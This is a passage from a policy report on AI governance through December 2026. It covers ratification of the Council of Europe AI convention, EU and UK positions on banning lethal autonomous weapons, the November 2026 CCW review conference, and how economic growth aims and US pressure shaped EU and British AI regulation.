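But if a local council hired the same firm to rank people waiting for social housing, the firm would be acting for a public authority, and the convention would apply in full whichever option the government had chosen for companies. Under the June 2022 draft, the score would have been illegal in both countries, whoever used it, if housing counted as an essential service.

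### Signatures and ratifications by December 2026

The convention had ten signatories on the first day: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Norway, Moldova, San Marino, the UK, Israel, the United States and the EU. Canada and Japan signed later. Signing expresses support, but the treaty binds only signatories that ratify it. It takes effect only after five have ratified, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. Early drafts required six ratifications, including four by member states.

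By September 2026 only the EU had ratified the convention, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* ("Easy to sign, harder to keep", 2026). The European Parliament had approved ratification in March. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period, which starts with the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories had ratified that September, it could not have taken effect before 1 January 2027, so it was not binding on anyone in December 2026.

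The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three by Council of Europe members. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member. No EU government was among the first signatories, as the EU had signed on matters that its own law covers. If EU countries continue to leave ratification to the EU, the three must come from the 19 members outside it, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the UK. British ratification would then be more important for bringing the treaty into force, because the UK would be one of 19 possible countries rather than one of 46.

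The EU has chosen to apply the convention's principles to private companies through the AI Act and its other laws. The European Commission attached the declarations to its June 2025 proposal, in *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). The UK can wait until it ratifies the convention to declare its own choice.

On 23 June 2026 Lord Clement-Jones asked in the House of Lords when that would be. He reminded the government that it had said "existing laws and measures will be enhanced" after ratification, and asked whether it was time for Britain to champion binding international obligations. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that the convention was "flexible" and created no new human rights obligations, according to Westminster Brief. She said states had "broad discretion" over how to implement it, "including sector-led regulation". She gave no date and did not say which laws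 the government would enhance.

Her answer suggests that the UK would choose "other appropriate measures" for companies, since it already relies on sector regulators. Her answer also makes the delay harder to understand, because the treaty should be easy to ratify if it requires so little.

Portfolio offers two possible reasons why governments in general have hesitated. Ratification takes legal checks, consultation between ministries and often a vote in parliament. Governments may also be wary of the Conference of the Parties, which would start work once the treaty took effect. The Conference could not punish anyone, but it could recommend how to interpret the treaty, and parties would have to report to it within two years of joining. A party might have less freedom under a flexible clause if other governments kept asking what it had assessed and why it had banned nothing.

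### Are optional bans empty, or do they bring more states in?

The convention's wording supports its critics, because a government can join, ban nothing and still comply. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio summarises, calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments gain a reputation for supporting human rights in AI without having to change their laws immediately. Signing still has some legal effect, because the law of treaties bars a signatory from acting in ways that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. But it would be hard to show that private social scoring defeated the purpose of a treaty that does not mention it.

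The disappointment stems partly from the Council of Europe's decision to write a binding treaty, which De Capitani, in *The CoE Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*, says had "created a lot of hopes and expectations". De Capitani asks whether the organisation is losing its compass. The Council has a human rights court and decades of experience with binding duties. If even its members could not agree to outlaw social scoring, campaigners have reason to doubt that the UN General Assembly could.

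Defenders of the optional clause argue that a treaty copying the AI Act's prohibitions might have kept away some of the signatories from outside the Council of Europe, which include the United States, Israel, Canada and Japan. Even EU governments were still arguing about live facial recognition in 2022 and 2023, so it would have been very difficult to agree on a list that the United States would also accept. A weak duty that covers the leading AI power could also protect more people than a strong one that covers only countries that already have similar laws.

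The ratification record counts against this second view, because giving up mandatory bans has not yet brought the results its defenders hoped for. The convention's flexibility attracted signatures, but two years later only one party had ratified it, and that party already had the strictest bans. This does not prove that the optional clause was a mistake, since a tougher text might have attracted even less support.

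Negotiators could also have considered a binding ban on social scoring alone, instead of choosing between the June 2022 list and no list. Nearly all countries had accepted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, which opposes social scoring and mass surveillance, and such a ban would have tested whether they would commit to that position in law. Negotiators would have had to define social scoring, but the first draft already had a definition close to the one the EU later adopted.

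Governments can still add bans to the convention. Every party would have to accept an amendment, so one government could block it. A protocol, which is a separate agreement attached to a treaty, would bind only the governments that ratified it. The 1985 ozone convention contained no limits on chemicals, and governments added them two years later through the Montreal Protocol, which Lord Clement-Jones had cited as a model. The Council of Europe similarly adopted a general convention on biomedicine in 1997 and a protocol banning human cloning the following year. The UK signed neither, although it banned reproductive cloning in its own law in 2001.

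## European and British positions on banning autonomous weapons

The Council of Europe's convention does not cover national defence, and the AI Act does not cover military systems. Governments have therefore debated autonomous weapons mainly at the United Nations, where each European country speaks and votes for itself. Austria wants a treaty, while France and Germany want to ban some weapons and limit the rest. Poland has abstained in recent votes, and the UK argued for years that existing law was enough.

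### What makes a weapon autonomous

A lethal autonomous weapon system chooses and attacks targets using sensor data after a person switches it on. That person decides to use force but may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when. Most drones used in Ukraine do not qualify, because a pilot picks the target on a screen. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (War on the Rocks, 2026) describes a fully autonomous Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in that war.

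Many governments and campaigners want every weapon to remain under "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British non-profit Article 36 introduced in 2013. No treaty defines it, but most versions require the person in charge to understand how the weapon will behave where it is used, have enough time and information to judge whether an attack is lawful, be able to stop it, and answer for the result. Simply pressing an approval button does not meet these requirements. According to War on the Rocks, military officers in Gaza reported spending only 20 seconds reviewing a target that an algorithm had picked.

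EU members refer to "human judgement and control" when discussing autonomous weapons, while the UK prefers "context-appropriate human involvement". "Involvement" could mean a decision taken hours before an attack, whereas "control" suggests that someone can steer or stop it.

### How the talks in Geneva work

Most of the negotiation on autonomous weapons takes place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons whose effects are excessively cruel or indiscriminate. Its 128 parties add new rules through separate protocols, such as the 1995 protocol banning blinding lasers.

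The parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal that everyone else supports. In the 1990s, governments that wanted to ban landmines became frustrated with this rule and negotiated their own treaty outside the UN process. Governments did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties are strict, but the United States and Russia joined neither.

In an interview with Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation recalled that a UN human rights expert raised the problem of autonomous weapons in 2013. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held expert meetings each year from 2014 to 2016 and then created a permanent Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without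 prejudging its nature". This wording allowed supporters and opponents of a treaty to work on the same text.

That year Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. He has called letting autonomous weapons kill people "crossing a moral red line", as WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported.

The Netherlands chaired the expert group, which adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the chair's remarks to a UN (2026) preparatory meeting. The report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on weapons that cannot comply.

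The United States, Russia and others had insisted on cuts to the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what was removed: references to design and development, to ethics, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The text also now covers only the law of war, not international law as a whole. Without the references to design and development, it is closer to a ban on use than a ban on capability, since an army could build a weapon that it would not be allowed to use.

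### The European Parliament and the EU's agreed position

The European Parliament has called for a ban since 2014, when it asked governments to prohibit fully autonomous weapons that could strike without human intervention. In September 2018 it voted by 566 to 47, with 73 abstentions, to urge EU governments to seek a binding treaty against weapons that lack meaningful human control over "the critical functions of selecting and attacking individual targets". The Parliament's resolutions are not binding.

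The Parliament and the Council wrote a narrower rule into law in 2021, when they created the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research. The fund may not support lethal autonomous weapons that strike people without the possibility of meaningful human control over the choice of target and the decision to attack. It may still pay for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures. This is the EU's only binding red line on autonomous weapons, and it restricts only EU funding, so a member state such as France or Poland could develop the same weapon with its own money.

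The EU's 27 member governments have jointly agreed on less than the European Parliament wants. In 2025 they sent the UN a common paper on military AI, the *Joint EU Reply to UNGA Resolution 79/239*. They wrote that "human judgement and control over the use of force must always be retained" and that people must remain accountable. They listed faster decisions, more precise strikes and cheaper maintenance as advantages of AI for armies. But they warned that faster operations leave less time for human judgement, and that an army acting quickly on an AI system's mistaken reading of the enemy's intentions could escalate a conflict by accident.

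The paper recommends international study of these problems but does not call for a ban or a treaty. This does not prove that the members opposed a ban, because the paper covers military AI in general and talks on autonomous weapons were under way elsewhere. The paper does show the limit of what all 27 governments agreed to, which was a principle without a rule for applying it. All of them have also endorsed two sets of voluntary commitments on responsible military AI, one from a series of summits that began in the Netherlands in 2023 and the other led by the United States.

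### The two-tier approach of France and Germany

France and Germany proposed a middle course in 2021 and developed it with other European countries, including Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. Under this proposal, states would ban lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, or that cannot comply with the law of war. They would regulate all other autonomous weapons by limiting their targets and where and how long they operate, training the people who use them, and ensuring that a human commander remains responsible.

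Critics can object that the ban would forbid only what is already illegal, since the law of war has long prohibited weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, whether or not a computer aims them. An explicit ban could still help, because a government accused of using such a weapon could no longer argue that the old rules don't apply to software. The duties in the second tier would add more, because the law of war does not currently specify how large an area an autonomous weapon may search, or for how long.

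In September 2025 France and Germany joined 40 other countries, 12 of them in NATO, in declaring that the expert group's draft was ready for negotiation. The UK did not join, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. A year later 76 countries favoured negotiating, including 70 parties to the CCW, more than half of its members.

### Austria's campaign for a treaty

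Austria has long pushed firmly for binding rules on autonomous weapons. In 2018 it proposed with Brazil and Chile that members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) negotiate a treaty to ensure meaningful human control over a weapon's critical functions. It then took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority vote, and led the resolutions of 2023, 2024 and 2025. In April 2024 it hosted a conference on the subject in Vienna with more than 140 countries.

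Austria disagrees with France and Germany mainly about legal form. All three accept that states should ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Austria insists on a treaty, whereas France and Germany joined a 42-country statement calling for "negotiations of an instrument", without specifying a binding one.

### The British position and how it has changed

British policy long depended on an unusual definition of autonomy. Military doctrine published in 2017 described an autonomous system as one that could understand "higher-level intent and direction". No weapon could do that, so the government could oppose autonomous weapons without giving up anything it owned or planned to buy. A House of Lords committee criticised the definition in 2018 because it differed from those used by other countries.

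The Ministry of Defence stated in a new policy in June 2022 that weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" were "not acceptable". When a member of the Lords asked whether the government would therefore support a treaty banning them, the minister answered that the UK "does not support calls for further legally binding rules", according to Parallel Parliament.

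In 2023 the defence minister James Cartlidge told MPs that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not plan to develop any, but he did not rule out AI in weapons, Forces News reported. It is hard to tell what this excludes, because the government has not adopted a working definition of an autonomous weapon. A witness told a House of Lords inquiry that year that ministers seemed uneasy with the term and were "a bit of an international outlier" on defining it, according to the UK Parliament transcript. The witness still thought that the policy was a good start and that the idea of context-appropriate human involvement was worth developing.

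A ban would cover very different weapons depending on the definition:

- Under the 2017 doctrine, it would cover no existing weapon.
- A paper that the United States submitted to the CCW with British support describes weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". That would cover many loitering munitions and also the automatic guns that warships use against incoming missiles.
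- Under the 2022 policy, it would cover any weapon with too little human involvement for the circumstances, and the government using the weapon would decide how much was enough.

Watts told the same inquiry in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that weapons with autonomous functions are already in wide use around the world. A ban based on the American definition would therefore have to exempt defences that few people object to. Article 36 (2023) also objected to the word "lethal" in that definition, because death is a possible result of using a weapon and not a feature of it. A drone that attacks an unoccupied radar station selects its own target in the same way as one that kills people.

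UK ministers have since become less negative about new rules without endorsing a treaty. Asked in October 2024 whether the UK supported one, Lord Coaker pointed to the expert group's mandate, which the UK had accepted, according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2024). In a paper for the CCW, the UK government (2025) called the group's discussions "constructive and detailed". After the November 2026 conference, the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that the UK had joined the consensus on preparing an instrument, and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use force. The new work includes considering whether the law of war needs further development, according to UA.News's *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, although the UK had previously said it did not.

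British defence policy is moving towards more autonomous systems. The government's Defence Investment Plan sets aside more than $6.6 billion for them by 2030, according to War on the Rocks. In August 2026, Prime Minister Burnham signed an agreement letting the UK train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. In October, the Foreign Office minister Uma Kumaran described the UK's international work on military AI as building understanding of its risks and promoting responsible use through the UN, NATO and the voluntary summits, but did not mention prohibitions (UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026)).

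### How five countries voted in the General Assembly

The General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, asking the Secretary-General to collect governments' views in a report. In 2024 the Assembly set up informal talks in New York, open to countries outside the CCW, and in 2025 it urged CCW members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations".

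| Country | December 2023 | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | For | For | For |
| France | For | For | For |
| Germany | For | For | For |
| Poland | For | Abstained | Abstained |
| United Kingdom | For | For | For |
| All countries (for, against, abstaining) | 152, 4, 11 | 166, 3, 15 | 164, 6, 7 |

The British votes in favour are consistent with opposing a treaty, since none of the three resolutions required anyone to negotiate one. Britain also showed some independence from the United States, which voted for the first two and against the third.

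Poland is the exception among the five. It abstained in 2024, as did Ukraine and the three Baltic states, which suggests that countries close to Russia were wary of limits that their most likely enemy would ignore. Poland left the landmine treaty in February 2026 for much the same reason.

In October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a stronger draft that called on CCW members to negotiate additional rules. The vote was 163 to five, with nine abstentions, according to allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea, so none of the countries in the table voted against it.

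### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's members meet every five years to review the convention, and campaigners treated the conference of 16 to 20 November 2026 as their best chance of starting treaty talks. Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the seven countries that formally proposed negotiating binding rules. The United States suggested spending five years on non-binding guidelines.

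Reports differ on France and Germany's position. WGCU counted them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's coverage, lists them with the UK, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. It also reports that European and NATO states were willing to accept a new protocol. France and Germany had been ready to negotiate since 2025 without insisting on a treaty, so both accounts may be partly true. The Guardian's account of the UK position matches what ministers had been saying for years.

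The talks ended early on Saturday 21 November. Russia had led the opposition, and diplomats accused it of deliberate obstruction but thought the American delegation had looked for a compromise. The conference agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", its president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group has two years to develop the instrument and must recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. The president expected the work to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate, so the two-tier approach is likely to shape the discussion.

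Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Guterres's target of a treaty by the end of 2026 was missed, and that about 100 countries had supported binding rules within a fairly short time. Because decisions still require consensus, Russia or the United States can also block a protocol in 2028. Austria and its partners could then negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as was done for landmines, but without the countries most likely to build the weapons.

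### One loitering munition under each position

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose an officer sets one to search a 10 km by 10 km area for armoured vehicles for up to an hour. The drone detects something that matches its stored description of a tank and attacks without human approval.

Under the European Parliament's 2018 position, a drone that selects an individual tank after an officer has chosen the kind of target and the place would probably be illegal. A government could argue that the officer's limits amount to meaningful control, and the Parliament's wording does not specify how tight those limits would have to be.

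France and Germany could accept the drone because it works within a chain of command and under limits that a person set. It would belong in the regulated tier. They would want rules on how large an area it searches and for how long, and it would have to reliably tell a tank from a tractor.

Austria's formula requires human control over critical functions, so its negotiators would have to decide whether choosing the square counts as control over target selection. If it does, Austria would reach the same result as France and Germany, but with binding limits.

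The UK could also use the drone. The officer's choices could count as context-appropriate involvement. The law of war would already require the officer to consider whether civilians were in the area, what harm they might suffer and whether the attack could be called off. The limits would come from British policy and existing law rather than a new international rule.

If the army reprogrammed the drone to hunt people carrying rifles in a town, the treaty the Red Cross wants would ban it whatever limits the officer set, because it would ban all weapons that directly target humans. The Red Cross fears that a machine cannot recognise soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, whom the law protects. Under the two-tier approach, states would ban the drone if it could not recognise such soldiers. The British government would decide the same question under existing law, in its own legal review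 of the weapon.

France, Germany and the UK would all reject the drone if the army also removed the limits on place and time and left nobody able to recall it. The three governments therefore disagree less about which weapons are unacceptable than about whether to set this out in an international agreement.

### Why governments limit the police but not their armies

The EU bans police from using live facial recognition to look for pickpockets in a railway station, but its members have not agreed to ban drones that select and kill human targets autonomously. European governments and the UK give several reasons for treating armies differently from police.

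The EU and the UK consider war to be governed by its own law. A police officer may normally shoot only to protect life, whereas a soldier may attack enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat. Rules on police use of cameras protect everyone who walks past them, and cannot simply be applied to a battlefield. This explains why police and armies need different rules, but it does not show that armies need no new ones. The Red Cross objects that the existing law of war assumes a human is judging the situation.

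Military value is another reason. Pollard said that autonomous weapons reduce the risk to soldiers and keep working in "contested and access-denied environments". An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that must wait for permission is then useless. A rule requiring a person to approve every strike would therefore hinder an army much more than the rule requiring a judge's approval hinders the police.

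Governments also worry that an army that gives up autonomous weapons might face a rival that still has them, a problem police forces don't have when they give up facial recognition. The 2025 strategic defence review warned that Britain's competitors were unlikely to keep to "common ethical standards", as an MP quoted it in Westminster Brief's *Autonomous weapons systems*. This is a strong argument against giving up the weapons unilaterally, but a weaker one against a treaty, which is meant to bind competitors too. Still, Russia's conduct in Geneva gives the governments some reason to doubt that a treaty would bind them.

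Armies gave up blinding lasers easily because few depended on them and governments agreed on the ban before the lasers were in common use. Autonomous drones are already spreading, and the UK has budgeted billions for autonomous systems, so campaigners for a ban can rely less on this precedent each year.

The British answer to the Red Cross is consistent but incomplete. If a drone cannot recognise surrender, a commander may not lawfully send it where soldiers are likely to surrender. But to follow that rule, the commander has to know what the drone will fail to recognise. References to predictability, reliability and explainability might have obliged states to find out, but they were among those cut from the expert group's report in September.

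## How the pursuit of growth and ties with Washington affect both positions

Since 2024 the EU and the UK have both made economic growth a main aim of their AI policy. The Trump administration, in office since January 2025, objects to foreign rules on American technology companies. Critics in Brussels and London say that the pursuit of growth and American pressure have together made the EU and the UK less willing to adopt binding limits on AI. They can point to an EU proposal that the Commission dropped, EU duties that legislators postponed, and a British AI bill that ministers promised but never introduced. However, the EU has kept all its bans, added two, and begun to enforce its rules on the most capable models.

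### The Draghi report

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on the EU's economy at the Commission's request. He found that the EU had fallen behind the United States mainly because it had so few large technology companies, with only four of the world's top 50. He named regulation as one of several causes, and estimated that the EU needed to invest an extra €750 billion to €800 billion a year. He also criticised overlaps between the AI Act and data protection law, and noted that some leading models already exceeded the computing threshold that triggers extra duties.

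A year later Draghi said in a Brussels speech that the bans had taken effect without major complications, but the EU should pause the next stage, the duties on "high-risk" systems such as recruitment software. Legislators later did almost exactly what he suggested.

### The withdrawal of the AI liability directive

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in 2022 to help people harmed by AI win compensation. If recruitment software rejects a well-qualified applicant because of her ethnic origin, she may have to prove that someone was at fault and that the fault caused her loss before she can get damages. This is difficult when only the company knows how the software works.

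According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), the proposed AI Liability Directive would have let a court order a company to hand over technical documents once a claim looked plausible. If the claimant then proved fault, the court would have presumed that the fault caused the harm unless the company showed otherwise. The EU's revised law on defective products does not fill the gap left by the directive, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial loss.

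The directive contained no ban, so the EU did not lose a red line when the Commission withdrew it. But the directive would probably have helped victims of a banned practice to sue, because courts can use the AI Act's rules to judge fault.

The Commission's official reason for withdrawing the AI Liability Directive was "no foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. A week later, a Commission official told MEPs that the main reason was how difficult the proposal had been, Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports. In April, Henna Virkkunen instead said that member states would have implemented a directive in different ways, and that she preferred regulations, which apply identically everywhere (Euronews, 2025).

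The timing of the AI liability directive's withdrawal made critics suspicious. The US Vice-President, JD Vance, attacked European regulation in Paris on 11 February. The Commission published its work programme late that evening, and the withdrawal was the only final change to it, according to *EU Commission drops AI liability directive amid US criticism*, an article on the Turkish news site Harici. Axel Voss, a German centre-right MEP who had worked on the AI Act, blamed industry lobbyists.

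Vance's speech may have affected the timing of the withdrawal, but it was probably not the main cause. The proposal had been stuck for more than two years, and some MEPs already considered it unnecessary and premature. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers, users see EU's AI liability law dropped* that Virkkunen pushed strongly for the withdrawal, while Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the proposal, was not fully invested in defending it.

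It is doubtful that the withdrawal helped European growth. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, an American-backed lobby group, welcomed it, while Voss wrote that it would leave European start-ups facing 27 national legal systems, Sifted reported. Nannini similarly argues in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* that the resulting patchwork disproportionately burdens European companies. That is a good argument against the decision but weak evidence of the motive, since Virkkunen could have sincerely believed that fewer laws would help.

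### Virkkunen's denial

Virkkunen denied that American pressure was behind the EU's deregulation. She told the Financial Times that the Commission had dropped the directive to cut bureaucracy and make Europe more competitive, according to Gülen's *Europe dials back AI rules and officials deny U.S. influence* (2025). In Portfolio's summary of the interview, she said the EU was acting on its own ambition and would not weaken enforcement of its rules on online platforms. She added that the forthcoming Code of Practice for general-purpose models would ask companies to report only what the AI Act already required.

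Her denial is weak evidence either way, because she had reason to make it even if it were false. Mügge and Saari (2025), in *The EU AI Policy Pivot*, point out that an EU that admitted to giving in would lose credibility as a regulator. They still doubt that the EU simply gave in, and call the directive's end a sign of "dissensus, not consensus". In their view, supporters of competitiveness wanted deregulation, supporters of digital sovereignty wanted Europe to build its own technology, and slow policymaking in Brussels frustrated both.

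### The AI Continent plan and the amending law

Virkkunen presented the AI Continent Action Plan on 9 April 2025, a few hours before MEPs questioned her about the directive. The Commission hoped to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. It also promised a help desk for companies struggling with the AI Act. The plan did not change any rules, but seven months later the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, the first set of amendments to the Act.

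The amending law has been in force since 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives its aims as simplifying the rules, reducing the burden on companies and dealing with acknowledged problems in applying the Act. Legislators moved the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery apply from August 2028. The law also eases requirements for some categories of business, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

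Because of the delay, job applicants will wait another 16 months for the duties on risk management and human oversight that might prevent hiring tools from treating them unfairly.

Legislators kept the original dates for the bans and the rules for general-purpose models (CMS, 2026). They also added the two bans on sexual images and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. National Law Review warns companies against treating the law as a broad pause on AI regulation.

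### What Washington demanded of the EU

In Paris, Vance complained about "onerous international rules" on American companies. Later that month Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose taxes or regulations discriminated against American firms. Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in April 2025 to oppose the draft Code of Practice. That November, days after the Commission proposed the amending law, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told EU ministers they should loosen their digital rules if they wanted lower tariffs on steel and aluminium.

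The best evidence that pressure changed a text comes from the drafts of the Code. The December 2024 draft required every signatory to examine the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. In the next draft, in March 2025, companies only had to consider it as one of several additional risks. Meyer (2025) reported in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* that MEPs who had helped shape the AI Act feared the EU was weakening the rules because of American lobbying and the Trump administration.

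But the independent experts who drafted the Code had a legal reason for the change. The Code deals with systemic risks, and discrimination is not specific to the most advanced models. The March draft also came before the American letter. The final Code, published three months after the letter, kept the main safety duties, so the letter did not achieve its main purpose.

The evidence that Washington influenced the amending law is mixed. In November 2025 a senior EU official told the Financial Times that the Commission had been discussing changes to the AI Act with the Trump administration as part of its work on simplification. But the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mistral AI and the chip equipment maker ASML, had already asked that July for a two-year pause that would have included the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission refused to postpone those rules,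 but it had a practical reason to postpone the others, because the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance.

### The UK's growth plan and the missing AI bill

In January 2025 the British government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan and accepted its 50 recommendations, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford. They included more public computing power and "AI Growth Zones", where data centre developers would get planning permission and electricity more quickly. Clifford also advised ministers to keep Britain's light regulation as an advantage over stricter countries. Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, wanted to "mainline" AI into the country's veins and relied largely on American investment to do it, according to Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026). Also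 in January 2025, ministers replaced the chair of the competition authority with a former head of Amazon's British business.

Labour had won the 2024 election on a promise of binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The government planned a short bill that would have required them to submit models to the AI Security Institute for testing. That would have given the institute in law the access that it still depends on companies to grant. Press reports in early 2025 gave two reasons for the delay:

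- Ministers feared a backlash from the Trump administration, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*.
- They did not want to deter AI companies from expanding in Britain, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*.

The government then decided to combine the testing rules with a settlement of the copyright dispute between AI companies and artists, which made the bill larger and harder to finish. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, warned that the delay might reflect an effort to align with Washington (Jackson (2025), in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*). Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* linked the delay to the government's refusal to sign the Paris declaration and to hopes of avoiding tariffs.

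Burnham suggested before taking office that he would abandon his predecessor's "tech boosterism" and support stronger enforcement, but he has not introduced the bill either. At Labour's conference in autumn 2026, Kanishka Narayan claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

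John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who copies their work without permission, but the developer probably commits no crime and can buy licences instead. Narayan's argument also weakens one of the government's objections to a ban. If nobody can build superintelligence in Britain, a ban would cost British industry very little.

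By December 2026 the UK government's stated policy was to seek international agreement before introducing dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). However, it had added a clause on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill through an amendment tabled on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause will help the government understand how AI security incidents happen, and further rules will follow after consultation with industry.

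Commentators disagree about how much power the clause gives ministers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that they could inspect developers anywhere in the world, require tests and impose sanctions. For example, a developer whose model is used by an energy company could fall under the bill as a critical supplier. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much narrower power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When Onwurah asked for an example of such an incident, the minister said he might have to write to her. Smith opposes the clause, and Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, wants it to go further. Neither describes a rule that would forbid a model or a capability.

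### The technology agreement with the United States

In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, the UK and US signed an informal memorandum known as the Tech Prosperity Deal. They agreed to cooperate on nuclear energy, quantum technology and AI research, promote exports of data centres and AI models, align their AI policies and develop standards together. Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal.

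The deal stalled within months. According to Kirkwood, the Americans objected to British restrictions on farm products, to the Online Safety Act, which regulates online platforms, and to the Digital Services Tax, a 2% tax on large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. Talks restarted in February 2026 but remained stuck on the tax and online safety, and the United States threatened 100% tariffs on countries introducing digital taxes. Burnham's government has said it is willing to discuss the tax, though reportedly only to replace it with a global solution. OpenAI has pulled out of its planned British investment.

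None of these reported demands concerned limits on AI models, but Britain had no AI law for American negotiators to oppose, so this does not show that Washington would have accepted such limits. If ministers dropped the testing bill because they expected American objections, Washington influenced the decision without having to object.

Washington put more direct pressure on Britain in September 2026, when it delayed the institute's access to new American models. An unnamed person familiar with the British government's thinking said ministers wanted international cooperation but worried that signing formal agreements could alienate the White House, according to an Armenian translation of a press report, mitk.am's *Թրամփի պատճառով Բերնհեմի՝ արհեստական բանականության (ԱԲ) ոլորտին առնչվող ծրագրերն արդեն իսկ խաթարվել* (2026). This is the most direct evidence that relations with Washington affected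 a British decision about AI agreements, but it comes from one anonymous source.

The two countries also moved closer on defence that week. The Ministry of Defence's AI taskforce and its American counterpart will develop systems that both armed forces can use, partly to protect critical infrastructure (Business Quarter, *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure*, 2026).

### Growth, dependence or doubt

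Economic ambition, dependence on the United States, and doubt about whether regulation would work could each explain why governments held back. They are hard to separate because all three can lead to the same decision. Comparing the rules governments kept with those they dropped helps to distinguish them.

| Rule | Stage in early 2025 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU bans in Article 5 | In force | Kept, with two added |
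| EU duties on the most capable models | Adopted, not yet in force | Began on time |
| EU duties on high-risk uses | Adopted, not yet in force | Postponed |
| EU liability directive | Proposed | Withdrawn |
| UK testing bill | Promised | Not introduced |
| UK Online Safety Act and Digital Services Tax | In force | Kept |

Governments kept the laws already in force, even when American officials threatened tariffs over them. The rules they gave up were mostly unfinished. An international ban on dangerous capabilities would be a new rule, and it would affect American companies first.

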